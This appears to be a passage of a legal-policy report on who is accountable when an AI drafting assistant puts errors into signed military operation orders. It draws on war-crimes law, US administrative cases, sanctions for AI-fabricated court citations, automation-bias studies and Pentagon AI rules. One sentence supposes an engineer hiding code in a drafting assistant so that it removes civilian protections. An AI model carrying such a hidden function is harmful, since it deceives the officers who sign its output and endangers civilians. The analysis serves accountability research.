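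A captain who deliberately tells the assistant to end the restriction at 0800, because he hopes the battalion will shell the families, is in a much worse legal position. The post-war judges convicted staff officers who put criminal ideas into orders, and using software to write the text would not excuse him. He has also deceived everyone who handles the order after him. The commander signs it without noticing and the gunners fire in good faith, so the captain may have committed the crime through them.

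The captain's lawyer could reasonably argue that the captain did not commit the crime through another person. Buchan and Tsagourias describe that as controlling the other person's will, and the captain did not control whether the observer would see vehicles or call for fire, so his plan might have come to nothing. American prosecutors would have an easier time under Article 77 of the military code, which requires only that he caused the act.

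Many real cases would fall between these two captains. An officer might ask the assistant to "simplify the fire restrictions", and it might merge two time periods into one. He did not ask for that change, but his instruction made one likely. Whether he was negligent depends on what the unit had taught him about the tool and whether he compared the result with the source.

### The validator

The validator is the easiest person to discipline because the headquarters assigned him the duty by name. If he was supposed to compare the brigade's restrictions with the division's and skipped the page about the road, the prosecutor has a simple case of dereliction.

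An officer who falsely records that he made the comparison may face a more serious charge, and a much heavier sentence, than one who negligently misses an error. Under Article 107 of the American military code, anyone who signs an official document he knows to be false, with intent to deceive, can be confined for up to five years.

The validator is much harder to convict of a war crime. Under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and there must be a crime to assist. A validator who noticed the wrong hours but approved them to save time had no such purpose. If he approved them because he wanted the families dead, a court could treat him like the captain who deliberately changed the hours.

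A signing officer can usually rely on a validator's approval, and has to if the order is forty pages long. But Scharf and Bazzy note that a commander may not rely unreasonably on his subordinates' assurances. If he gave the validator four minutes to review the order, or knew that the validator had no copy of the division's order, he had reason to know that the approval was unreliable.

Bo expects cases like this to become more common. As AI systems do more of the targeting work and people mainly supervise, the human contribution to a wrongful attack will often be a failure to supervise, so she predicts that criminal law will pay more attention to omissions. She also cites the concept of a forced error, a mistake that earlier conditions in the system made inevitable. A validator who misses a line in the ninth order of the week, after thirty hours awake, may have made one.

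### The superior who imposed the tool or the tempo

Whoever sets the conditions that force a signing officer into an error can be held responsible for it. For example, a division commander might tell his brigades to draft every order with the AI assistant and issue each one within six hours, without giving them any validators. Three brigades then report garbled times, and he changes nothing.

Scharf and Bazzy find a real example in the reports on Lavender. Early in the war in Gaza, the rules reportedly let officers accept the system's lists with little scrutiny. Analysts often spent about twenty seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was male. Scharf and Bazzy argue that responsibility has to extend beyond the analysts to the commanders who authorised and maintained such a weak review.

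That is persuasive as a moral judgment, but the division commander is hard to hold legally liable. He did not order anyone to attack civilians. He is not liable as a superior either, because none of his subordinates committed a crime when the brigade shelled the road by mistake. Even if one of them had, Article 28 covers crimes committed "as a result of" his failure to exercise control. Buchan and Tsagourias recount that the judges in Bemba's case disagreed about what this means. Some asked whether the crimes would have happened without the failure, some required a high probability that proper control would have prevented them, and others saw no need for a causal link. On the stricter views, the defence could argue that a staff with two days to write the order might have missed the same digit.

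The three reports do make him vulnerable to a charge of dereliction. Spadaro explains that an autonomous weapon's first failure may not be a crime by anyone, but it puts the operator and his superior on notice. If they keep using the weapon and an operator later commits a war crime with it, the superior may be responsible for not preventing it. To be safe, he might have to order the weapon out of use until someone corrects it. A division commander who hears that a drafting assistant changes restrictions on fire has received the same kind of warning.

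The signing officer's successor may also be held responsible, although international courts have refused to hold a new commander responsible as a superior for crimes committed before he took over. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with that case law, but it is hard to dispute their narrower point that a new commander who learns of a system's faults and keeps using it must answer for his own choice. They argue similarly that a commander who does not install an available correction should have known that the old version was more likely to fail.

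The brigade commander cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the division made him use the assistant. An instruction to use software is normally lawful, so he has to obey it, but he can still have someone check the output by hand. If six hours is too short for that, he should say so before he signs.

### Developers and procurement officers

Supporters of digital subordinates disagree about who commands them. Scharf and Bazzy count developers and procurement officers among the commanders. Buchan and Tsagourias, who want to extend the same doctrine, do not, because they hold that influence, however strong, is not command. In their view, a programmer could qualify only in very exceptional circumstances, when he works outside the chain of command but effectively runs the weapon together with the officer who deploys it. They exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who approve a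 weapon for military use, all of whom might still face other claims, such as a civil lawsuit.

Spadaro would ask instead whether the developer himself committed a war crime. The prosecutor would have to show that he had the required intent, that his work caused the attack, that it was connected with an armed conflict, and that the law of war applied at the time. That might be possible for an engineer who hides code in a drafting assistant to make it remove protections for civilians, but it is close to impossible for someone who helped train a general-purpose language model, perhaps years before the brigade went to war. He may have known that such models sometimes miscopy numbers, but he knew nothing about the road.

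Scharf and Bazzy argue that accessory liability would stop developers from remaining deliberately ignorant of how their systems behave, but it seems more likely to encourage this. Accessories are liable for what they knowingly contribute, so an engineer who avoids learning about failures is harder to convict than one who studies them. Scharf and Bazzy address this by including people who "should have known" what their contribution made possible, but the Rome Statute's rules on accessories do not contain those words.

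Procurement officers may also be responsible. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Bo cites law professor Paola Gaeta's suggestion that individuals who seriously fail in this review could be criminally responsible. However, it is doubtful that a program for writing orders falls into any of these categories. An official who buys an assistant after hiding test results that show it loosens restrictions on fire has plainly failed in his duty, but any case against him would more likely be brought under his own country's disciplinary or criminal law.

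### The officer who receives the order

The battalion commander who receives the order is the last person who can stop it. He cannot rely on the defence of superior orders in Article 33 of the Rome Statute if he knew the order was unlawful or if it was manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful under the article. The article does not expressly require anyone to disobey, but a soldier who carries out such an order has no defence, so in practice he has to refuse.

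American military law gives the recipient a similar choice. Courts-martial infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it does so at his own risk. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys has no defence if he knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

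The battalion commander in the road case does not need the defence of superior orders, because "No fire from 0600 to 0800" is a lawful instruction and he had no criminal intent when his battalion fired after 0800. Whether an order to "eliminate suspected observers" is lawful depends on what it means. The battalion may attack an enemy soldier who is directing artillery from a hillside, but the law requires it to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. If the order means that patrols should kill anyone who might be watching, it is unlawful, and probably manifestly so. It may be lawful if "eliminate" is a clumsy word for driving observers away. The commander would be sensible to ask the brigade which it meant.

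A battalion commander who knows that a machine wrote an order must still treat it as an order, and he cannot ignore a task because he dislikes how the brigade produced it. His knowledge does not affect whether the order is manifestly unlawful, because that depends on what the order tells him to do. Nor does knowing that a machine wrote the order mean that he knows it is illegal.

A battalion commander who knows that an AI assistant may have drafted an order should interpret odd instructions in it differently. Subordinates often follow a strange instruction because they assume the commander has a reason they can't see, such as intelligence he cannot share. That assumption is reasonable when an experienced officer chose the words, but weaker when an assistant may have produced them and the brigade commander may have signed without noticing. An unexplained change is then more likely to be a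 mistake, so the battalion commander has less reason to defer to it and more reason to call the brigade.

A battalion commander's responsibility for carrying out a brigade order depends on what he knows. If the brigade's last two orders contained invented control measures, and he relies on a third to fire close to a town without questioning it, he may be derelict even though he obeyed. If he knows only that the brigade uses AI, as many headquarters do, he can probably still assume that somebody checked the order, because he could not run a battalion if he had to confirm every line.

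The battalion's staff may also use an assistant to extract the battalion's tasks from the brigade's order. A wrong time can then pass through two assistants and two signatures. The second assistant will repeat the brigade's mistake in a clean, correctly formatted document, which will look more authoritative to each company commander than the evidence justifies.

### Liability without fault

If nobody in this chain had a guilty mind, lawmakers could impose strict liability, which means convicting a person for causing a harm, whatever he knew or intended. Scharf and Bazzy discuss two versions for military AI, one by Mia Swart and one by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, and reject the approach.

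Williams and Westlake rely on joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the Yugoslavia tribunal developed in the case of Duško Tadić in 1999. Under its widest form, a person who joins a criminal plan is also guilty of further crimes by other members if those crimes were a natural and foreseeable consequence. They argue that taking part in a collective system such as an AI-assisted military infrastructure should be enough for someone to be held responsible, regardless of individual intent.

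Scharf and Bazzy object that even this form of joint criminal enterprise requires foreseeability, so it is not strict liability. (They call the standard negligence in the text but a form of recklessness in a footnote, and the two are different.) They add that the Rome Statute does not include it and that the Cambodian tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes refused to apply it. A simpler objection is that joint criminal enterprise starts with a plan to commit crimes, while the brigade planned to defend a ridge and let civilians leave a town.

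Strict criminal liability would also make a commander who read the draft carefully but missed the wrong hour as guilty as one who never opened the file. Spadaro's objection to extending superior responsibility rests on the principle that nobody should be punished without fault, so it applies even more strongly to strict liability. Scharf and Bazzy think that strict liability would need a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute, but they doubt that states would agree to further binding rules. They also report fears that reopening the Geneva Conventions would weaken them.

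These objections to convicting people are much weaker against a rule that makes a state compensate the families whenever its drafting assistant contributes to a death, because that rule would label nobody a criminal.

### What the State owes

Existing law also holds the State responsible, even when no individual can be convicted. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, contains the same rule. If its armed forces break the law of war, the State has to make reparation, which can include compensation.

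Responsibility still requires a breach. In the road case, the most likely breach is a failure to take feasible precautions, a duty Spadaro traces to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. A lawyer for the families would argue that comparing two times of day was feasible and that the brigade had both documents.

Holding the State responsible avoids the problem that defeats a prosecutor, which is that no single person knew both relevant facts. The division's staff knew that the civilians would use the road until 1800, and the battalion knew that its guns were about to fire there. A criminal court has to assess each person's knowledge separately, but the division and the battalion are both parts of the same State, which can hardly defend itself by saying that its headquarters failed to pass on the correct hours.

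State responsibility does not guarantee payment. If the brigade had taken every feasible precaution and the battalion had still made an honest mistake, there might be no breach and nothing owed. Even when a breach is clear, the claim normally belongs to another State, and the families may have no court where they can bring it themselves. But the responsible State cannot shift the claim to the company that built the assistant by arguing that the model miscopied the hours, because the State's own brigade issued the order.

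## Does a signature still show that an officer judged the order independently?

A brigade order carries the same signature whether three people checked it line by line or nobody read it. After a disaster, investigators want to know which happened, but they have never been able to tell from the signature alone.

A signature on an order can be evidence of three things:

- Authority: the order binds the units that receive it.
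- Adoption: the signing officer has accepted the text as his own and answers for it.
- Deliberation: he thought about what the order would do and decided that his units should do it.

AI drafting does not change the authority of a signed order. A battalion has to act on the order without first investigating the brigade commander's state of mind, whether a captain or an AI drafted it.

A signature also still shows that the officer adopted the order, even if an AI drafted it. The post-war judges presumed that an order issued in a commander's name represented his will unless he repudiated it, and he can repudiate a sentence written by an AI as easily as one written by a captain. If anything, the signing officer now shares responsibility with fewer people, because an AI drafting assistant cannot be held responsible. Adopting an order does not by itself make him guilty, since guilt still depends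 on what he knew.

It is doubtful that a signature still shows deliberation. In the Army's planning process, the commander approves a course of action before the staff writes the order, so he has usually spent hours on the plan by the time he signs. That routine is why people could infer deliberation from a signature. It remains intact if the plans officer talks a defence through at the map and the AI assistant only formats what he said. But if the assistant supplies the time a ban on fire ends, such as 0800, no officer has thought about that time unless the commander considers it before signing.

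Officials, lawyers and judges, like military officers, sign documents that others have written. American civil cases have dealt with this problem for about a century.

### The Secretary of Agriculture and the 180 findings

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order capping what market agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute let him set rates only after a "full hearing". The agencies brought fifty suits, alleging that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his employees.

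In the Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary took sole responsibility for the result but had allegedly not listened to the oral argument, which an acting secretary had heard instead. Hughes allowed assistants to take, sift and analyse evidence, as long as the official who made the findings then weighed it himself.

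The Secretary stated in his order that he had given "careful consideration" to the entire record. The judges refused to treat this as conclusive, because doing so would let an official satisfy the law "by mere assertion". They sent the case back for a lower court to find out what he had actually done.

The Secretary, Henry Wallace, gave unusually candid testimony, which the Supreme Court recounted in *Morgan v. United States* (1938). The evidence, about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 of statistics, had come in before he took office. Wallace kept this record on his desk and occasionally "dipped into it" for a general sense of what it contained. He took the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home and read them. The officials who had conducted the case against the agencies wrote 180 findings. Wallace discussed the findings with them, changed a few rates and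 signed the order, which he described as "my own independent reactions to the findings" of those officials.

The judges said it was not their job to probe Wallace's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required, and they assumed he understood the evidence well enough. They struck the order down because the agencies had never seen the findings and so could not contest them. When the government asked for a rehearing, however, the judges added that Wallace had not based the necessary findings on his own consideration of the evidence, which sounds much more like a complaint about deliberation.

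The government's lawyers argued that Wallace had shown independent judgment by altering three of the most important rates. The agencies' lawyers replied that even filling in a blank schedule would not have shown it, because choosing a number does not prove that anyone weighed the evidence for it. The judges did not settle the point, and it will come up again whenever an officer changes two of the times in an AI draft and signs the other thirty-nine pages unchanged.

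Later in the same litigation, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that the trial court should never have let the agencies question Wallace about how he studied the record or consulted his subordinates. An American official who holds this kind of hearing therefore has a duty to deliberate, but courts will normally presume that he did.

Little of this applies directly to a brigade headquarters. Hughes distinguished rate-setting, which resembles a judge's work, from duties "of a purely executive character". An order to defend a ridge is clearly executive, and the enemy has no right to a hearing before an officer issues it. The rule against questioning officials doesn't fit either. A court reviewing livestock rates can decide whether they are lawful without examining the Secretary's thinking, but a court-martial trying an officer for ordering a crime has to decide what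 was in his mind. He may refuse to testify, so the prosecutor has to prove it from other evidence.

The judges' distrust of recitals does apply to orders drafted by AI, and so does their worry about separating the person who heard from the person who decided. A line at the end of an order certifying that the commander has reviewed its contents would prove as little as Wallace's "careful consideration". The acting secretary had at least heard the argument and could have told Wallace about it. When a drafting assistant supplies the hours of a fire restriction, there may be no one who has considered the reasons for those hours and could explain them to the commander.

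### When the machine does the signing

Officials used machines to sign documents long before machines could write them. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, addressed the autopen, a device that reproduces a person's signature, in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005). It concluded that the President may sign a bill by telling a subordinate to affix his signature, but may not delegate the decision to approve it. *What Does “Sign” Mean?* cites the opinion in connection with a bill that President Obama planned to have signed this way while he was abroad.

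The Office of Legal Counsel relied on a long line of precedents. In 1824 Attorney General William Wirt advised that a Treasury Secretary too ill to write could sign with a stamp or copperplate, because the mark would still be his act and the evidence of his assent. In 1917 an acting Attorney General allowed an engraved signature on the certificates of farm loan bonds if the circumstances made it the commissioner's "own conscious and deliberate act". Before the bonds went out, the commissioner also had to satisfy himself that each certificate was true.

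These opinions put no value on handwriting, which fits the military practice of letting a delegate sign "for the commander". They put great value on the decision behind the mark. An officer who let his staff attach his electronic signature to whatever the assistant produced would, on this reasoning, have signed nothing at all, because he would have handed over the decision along with the pen. (A general may delegate decisions much more freely than a President may delegate the approval of bills, but he has to delegate them to somebody.)

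An autopen, however, signs what a person has already decided, whereas a drafting assistant may determine part of what a person signs. The Office of Legal Counsel had no need to ask whether a President who holds the pen himself has read the bill. Wirt came closer to that question in 1824, when he assumed that the sick Secretary could still see what he was stamping, "so that one paper cannot be passed upon him for another". A commander who signs forty unread pages has lost that protection, because the software could have drafted a different order from the one he thinks he is signing, even if nobody intended to deceive him.

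### Lawyers and judges who signed AI-written text

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its claims have support, to the best of his knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court called this responsibility to check "personal" and "nondelegable".

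Since 2023, judges have applied the rule to lawyers who filed text written by chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, Steven Schwartz wrote a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca did not check whether the cases existed. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

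The drafter and the signers were even more clearly separate in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming case. Eight of the nine cases cited in a motion did not exist. The judge fined the lawyer who had produced the text with his firm's AI tool $3,000 and removed him from the case. He also fined two colleagues $1,000 each. Their signatures were on the motion, although they had not read it and did not know about the invented cases.

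The nearest military equivalent of the lawyers' violation is dereliction, not a war crime, because nobody had to prove that they meant to deceive the court. Rule 11 also shows that a written rule can attach a duty to deliberate to a signature. A commander's signature does not by itself certify deliberation, so a prosecutor has to find the duty to check in another source.

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions he cited. Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI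 tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual review.

These were experienced people who deliberate for a living, and their offices had a review procedure, yet their names still went onto text that nobody had checked. Outsiders found the errors, which is the part of the comparison that should worry an army most. Opposing lawyers are paid to look up every case in a court filing, and an invented case is easy to expose because it isn't in the law reports. Subordinates reading an operation order want to carry it out, and they can't look up whether the brigade commander meant 0800. Neals and Wingate could also withdraw their rulings, whereas a commander can cancel an order only until somebody acts on it.

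### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that Israeli analysts approved Lavender's targets in about twenty seconds each. He based this on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous. One of them said he spent that long on each target and handled dozens a day. He thought he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to Abraham's sources, the army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong about one time in ten.

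The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and in the army's directives.

The two sides flatly disagree about what the system did, but their accounts of the review could both be accurate. The military described what its directives required of analysts, while the officer described what he did. Neither the directives nor one man's recollection can establish how long analysts usually took. If the officer is right, he approved strikes with almost no deliberation, but his approvals still had authority, since the strikes went ahead, and he could be called to answer for them.

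Congress heard a similar complaint on 16 September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision-support systems alongside autonomous targeting tools and mentions the erosion of "meaningful human control". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance spoke about the approval button, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA about whether any discernment had occurred, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, about auditing.

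Klasing is concerned about what this section calls deliberation, and the button by itself supplies only authority and adoption. The witnesses offered judgments rather than measurements, and several work for organisations that campaign on the subject. A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials with a related worry, that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that faulty operations may have resulted. Their request for an inquiry does not establish that an AI error caused anything.

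### What reviewers catch

Experiments give firmer evidence, although the most useful ones come from medicine. Doctors are now in nearly the same position as a signing officer because they receive AI drafts of replies to patients' messages, which they can edit and send under their own names.

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave twenty practising primary care physicians a simulated inbox with prewritten drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Most of the physicians missed each error, and they sent between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. With only twenty participants, the exact percentages mean little. But the physicians were reading short messages in their own field, and operation orders are longer and cover several subjects, so officers may miss errors in them too.

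Training doesn't reliably prevent this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed twenty hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three cases. That group averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the group that received unaltered advice. The wrong advice made physicians noticeably worse at something they knew how to do, though the gap would have been much wider if they had followed it blindly.

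A larger experiment suggests that people are less likely to report an error when doing so makes more work for them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants review AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct every suggestion they flagged as wrong were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. A validator also has to deal with the errors he reports. He can approve the paragraph on the road and be finished with it, but if he rejects it he has to find the division's order, work out the correct hours and perhaps delay a document that the battalions are waiting for.

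Writers on command often cite higher failure rates. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) state that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong. They are summarising other people's research on automated advice in general, and such rates depend heavily on the task and on how obvious the error is, so the figure should not be read as the share of bad orders that officers would sign. They claim, more carefully, that people working with AI can do better than people alone but lose the advantage when they stop verifying its output.

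The section chiefs at Fort Polk caught some machine errors, so military reviewers can do it, but nobody had planted errors there, so the number they missed is unknown. An army could repeat the inbox experiment with only a few dozen officers, some orders with a known number of altered times and grid references, and a realistic deadline. The share of errors the officers missed would be better evidence of a signature's value than more argument about automation bias.

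### Reading three pages and reading twenty

An officer can only deliberate about a text he has had time to read, and AI makes it easy to produce more text. The Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a two-week exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which 61 students played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division and an AI system played the corps headquarters above them. The intelligence and executive summaries for this exercise had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but they averaged twenty when the AI wrote them.

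Assume that a page holds 400 words and that an officer reads 250 words a minute:

| Length of document | Words | Time to read one | Time to read six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pages | 1,200 | About 5 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 20 pages | 8,000 | 32 minutes | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 40 pages | 16,000 | 64 minutes | 6 hours 24 minutes |

An officer who receives a twenty-page document four minutes before it has to go out can read two and a half pages of it. In the twenty seconds the Israeli officer described, an officer could read about 83 words.

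These times are probably too short for orders. They assume a reading speed for ordinary prose, which is too fast for columns of grid references, and they allow for reading the document once but not for checking it. To catch the wrong hours on the road, somebody has to compare the brigade's text with the division's, which roughly doubles the reading if the two are of similar length.

The summaries in the exercise were training material rather than orders awaiting a signature, and the college compared different years without running a controlled test. Reading a long document also need not take up much of a planning cycle. Each brigade order at Fort Polk took about twenty-three hours, and half an hour of reading is a little over two percent of that. The extra reading is a greater burden on officers who handle shorter papers, because they may receive a dozen in a shift and the tool can lengthen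 every one.

The college instructor who wrote the article counts the extra pages as a gain in depth, but he also warns that relying on such tools may yield "voluminous but shallow products". Both descriptions could fit the same twenty pages, and a reader would have to read them all to find out. By the third day, the faculty was giving the AI its own summaries as reference material. Those summaries included updated statements of the commander's intent, which the Fort Polk captains would not let a machine write.

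An officer may have enough time to review an order but lack the expertise to judge it. The Small Wars Journal article describes an officer from the Army's medical service who ran the higher headquarters cell with limited experience of targeting or of planning intelligence collection. The AI enabled him to issue guidance in both fields, which the article presents as a success, and for training purposes it may have been. In a real headquarters, his signature on that guidance would be good evidence that he had the authority to issue it and had adopted it. It would be very poor evidence that he had deliberated, however long he spent reading, because he could not have recognised a bad answer.

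### The commander who never read the annexes anyway

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that signatures didn't prove deliberation before AI either, because commanders never read everything their human staffs wrote. A corps commander in 1944 did not check the ammunition tables, and the Marine Corps still doesn't expect the commander to sign every annex.

The reply is right about the signature, and people who study how headquarters work support it. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that military decisions come out of a process rather than a single moment of choice. Before an operation, for example, a staff lists the decisions the commander will probably face and the options for each. When the moment comes, the commander compares events with that list, so much of what looks like his judgment is the staff's earlier work.

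But the essay concludes that putting AI into the process changes what comes out of it. The commander could leave the ammunition tables unread because an artillery officer had thought about them. His signature reflected a good deal of deliberation, most of it by other people. Wallace's defence was similar. He had not read the 10,000 pages, but his subordinates had sifted them, and the judges were willing to assume that he understood the result. If software does the sifting and the commander still reads only the summary, he may not notice that the thinking he relied on is gone.

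A commander also used to know whose thinking was behind the order he signed. If he knew that one captain was careful with times and another was not, he could read the second captain's drafts more closely. Careless human drafts also tend to contain visible signs of carelessness, such as an unfinished paragraph or a unit's old name. An AI draft is as tidy where it has invented something as where it is right, so the commander has less to help him decide which parts to read more carefully.

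Armies have always issued orders containing lines that nobody considered. A tired staff officer can paste in last week's hours without thinking about them. A good AI assistant might reduce the number of such lines, and it could also give the staff more time to think about the few that matter. Whether they use the time that way depends on the headquarters, and the signature on an order doesn't show whether they did.

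Before he signs, the commander can point to any line that decides where people may fire or move and ask the responsible staff officer why it is there. A captain who has thought about the line can give a reason, such as that the division expects civilians on the road until six in the evening. If the captain says that the tool put it in, the commander knows that nobody has judged that line yet.

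## What do current rules require of those who sign and file AI-drafted orders?

A commander who asks why a line is in the order relies on the captain to answer candidly. Scattered rules cover whether anyone must tell him that an AI wrote the line, or keep the draft that would prove it. Most of these rules were written with weapons, software or office paperwork in mind.

The rules also differ in legal force. Statutes and regulations bind an officer, and disobeying a lawful order or general regulation is an offence under Article 92 of the American military code. A statement of principles commits the institution to an aim, and no court-martial could convict an officer merely for falling short of that aim. But a prosecutor in a dereliction case can use the statement to help show what duty the officer had.

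### A directive about weapons

The best-known American rule on military AI is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It governs how the department develops and uses weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. The directive applies only to weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so it does not cover a drafting assistant that produces only text, such as the one that wrote "0600 to 0800."

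The directive may still apply to the signing officer because of what his order directs. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that commanders who authorise or direct the use of autonomous weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. If the brigade's order sends up a drone that finds its own targets, this duty applies to the officer who signs, whoever drafted the paragraph. The directive adds no duty for an order that concerns ordinary howitzers.

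That boundary could change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, should itself be treated as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive might cover an assistant that wrote fire missions directly into an artillery network, though presumably not one that drafted the supply paragraph.

The Pentagon was supposed to revise the text by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, had given the secretary 90 days to issue an update. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. As of 4 December 2026, no reliable public report showed that the Pentagon had issued it.

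The memorandum makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that clause concern free speech, surveillance, and the privacy and civil liberties of Americans, not harm to foreign civilians. The White House's definition of the chain of command is more useful, because it describes a succession of individuals and so leaves no place for software. The White House also ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within the same 90 days. Either could contain rules for staff work, but outsiders could not read the annex.

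The Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The document is unclassified but unpublished. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the revision foresees AI systems that initiate actions while people monitor them, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without supplying any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that assurance describes practice and doesn't specify how much of a draft an officer has to check.

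### Principles and memos

In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the first, personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. This principle plainly covers an officer who uses an AI drafting assistant.

Under the traceability principle, the relevant personnel should understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. This makes it possible to trace how engineers built a system, but not who or what wrote a particular sentence in an order. A brigade could use a fully documented model and still not know the next day whether the model or a captain wrote "0800".

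A 2021 Pentagon memo added six tenets on putting responsible AI into practice. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on how well the department had followed them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of ten officials working on ten AI projects, some of them tools to improve tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo and do not have the status of a department instruction.

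Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so the proportions mean little. The staffing figures are more informative. The division that helps teach these guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. KJZZ also quotes a January 2026 memo committing the department to becoming an "AI-first" force, so adoption is growing while most of those posts remain unfilled.

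Congress could turn some of these aims into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a committee text that would require autonomous weapon systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. The text is not law, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress had still not settled its annual defence authorization act in early December 2026. Even if the text passed, this record-keeping duty would not obviously cover a changed hour in a written order.

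### Rules for the person at the keyboard

The instructions for people who use generative AI are more concrete. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that all personnel are accountable for outcomes and decisions made with the help of these tools. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) requires Marines who use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform, to evaluate and verify any output before they use it for official purposes. Under the same document, "the user is accountable for any products derived from the system".

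In a headquarters, however, the user is often a captain, and the commander who signs the order might never open the platform. Read literally, the rule makes the captain accountable for the draft and adds nothing to the responsibility the commander already has as the signing officer.

The rule also would not cover most orders in a real war. In January 2026, GenAI.mil could not take classified information, although the Marine Corps expected it to become available on more highly classified networks later. Staffs planning real operations would need other tools with their own rules.

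The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) is worded more loosely. It requires a "robust review process which may include the critical thinking skills of human expertise". Because it says "may", a unit could argue that checking the draft with software is enough.

The strictest American rule on disclosure is in *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which makes users responsible for labelling "any document" they created wholly or partly with a generative tool. A Marine staff that drafts an operation order with AI should therefore label it. The guidance lets users decide whether to add a citation and does not require them to mark which lines the tool wrote. The label gives a battalion some reason to query odd details, but it does not show whether the AI only corrected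 punctuation or invented a fire restriction.

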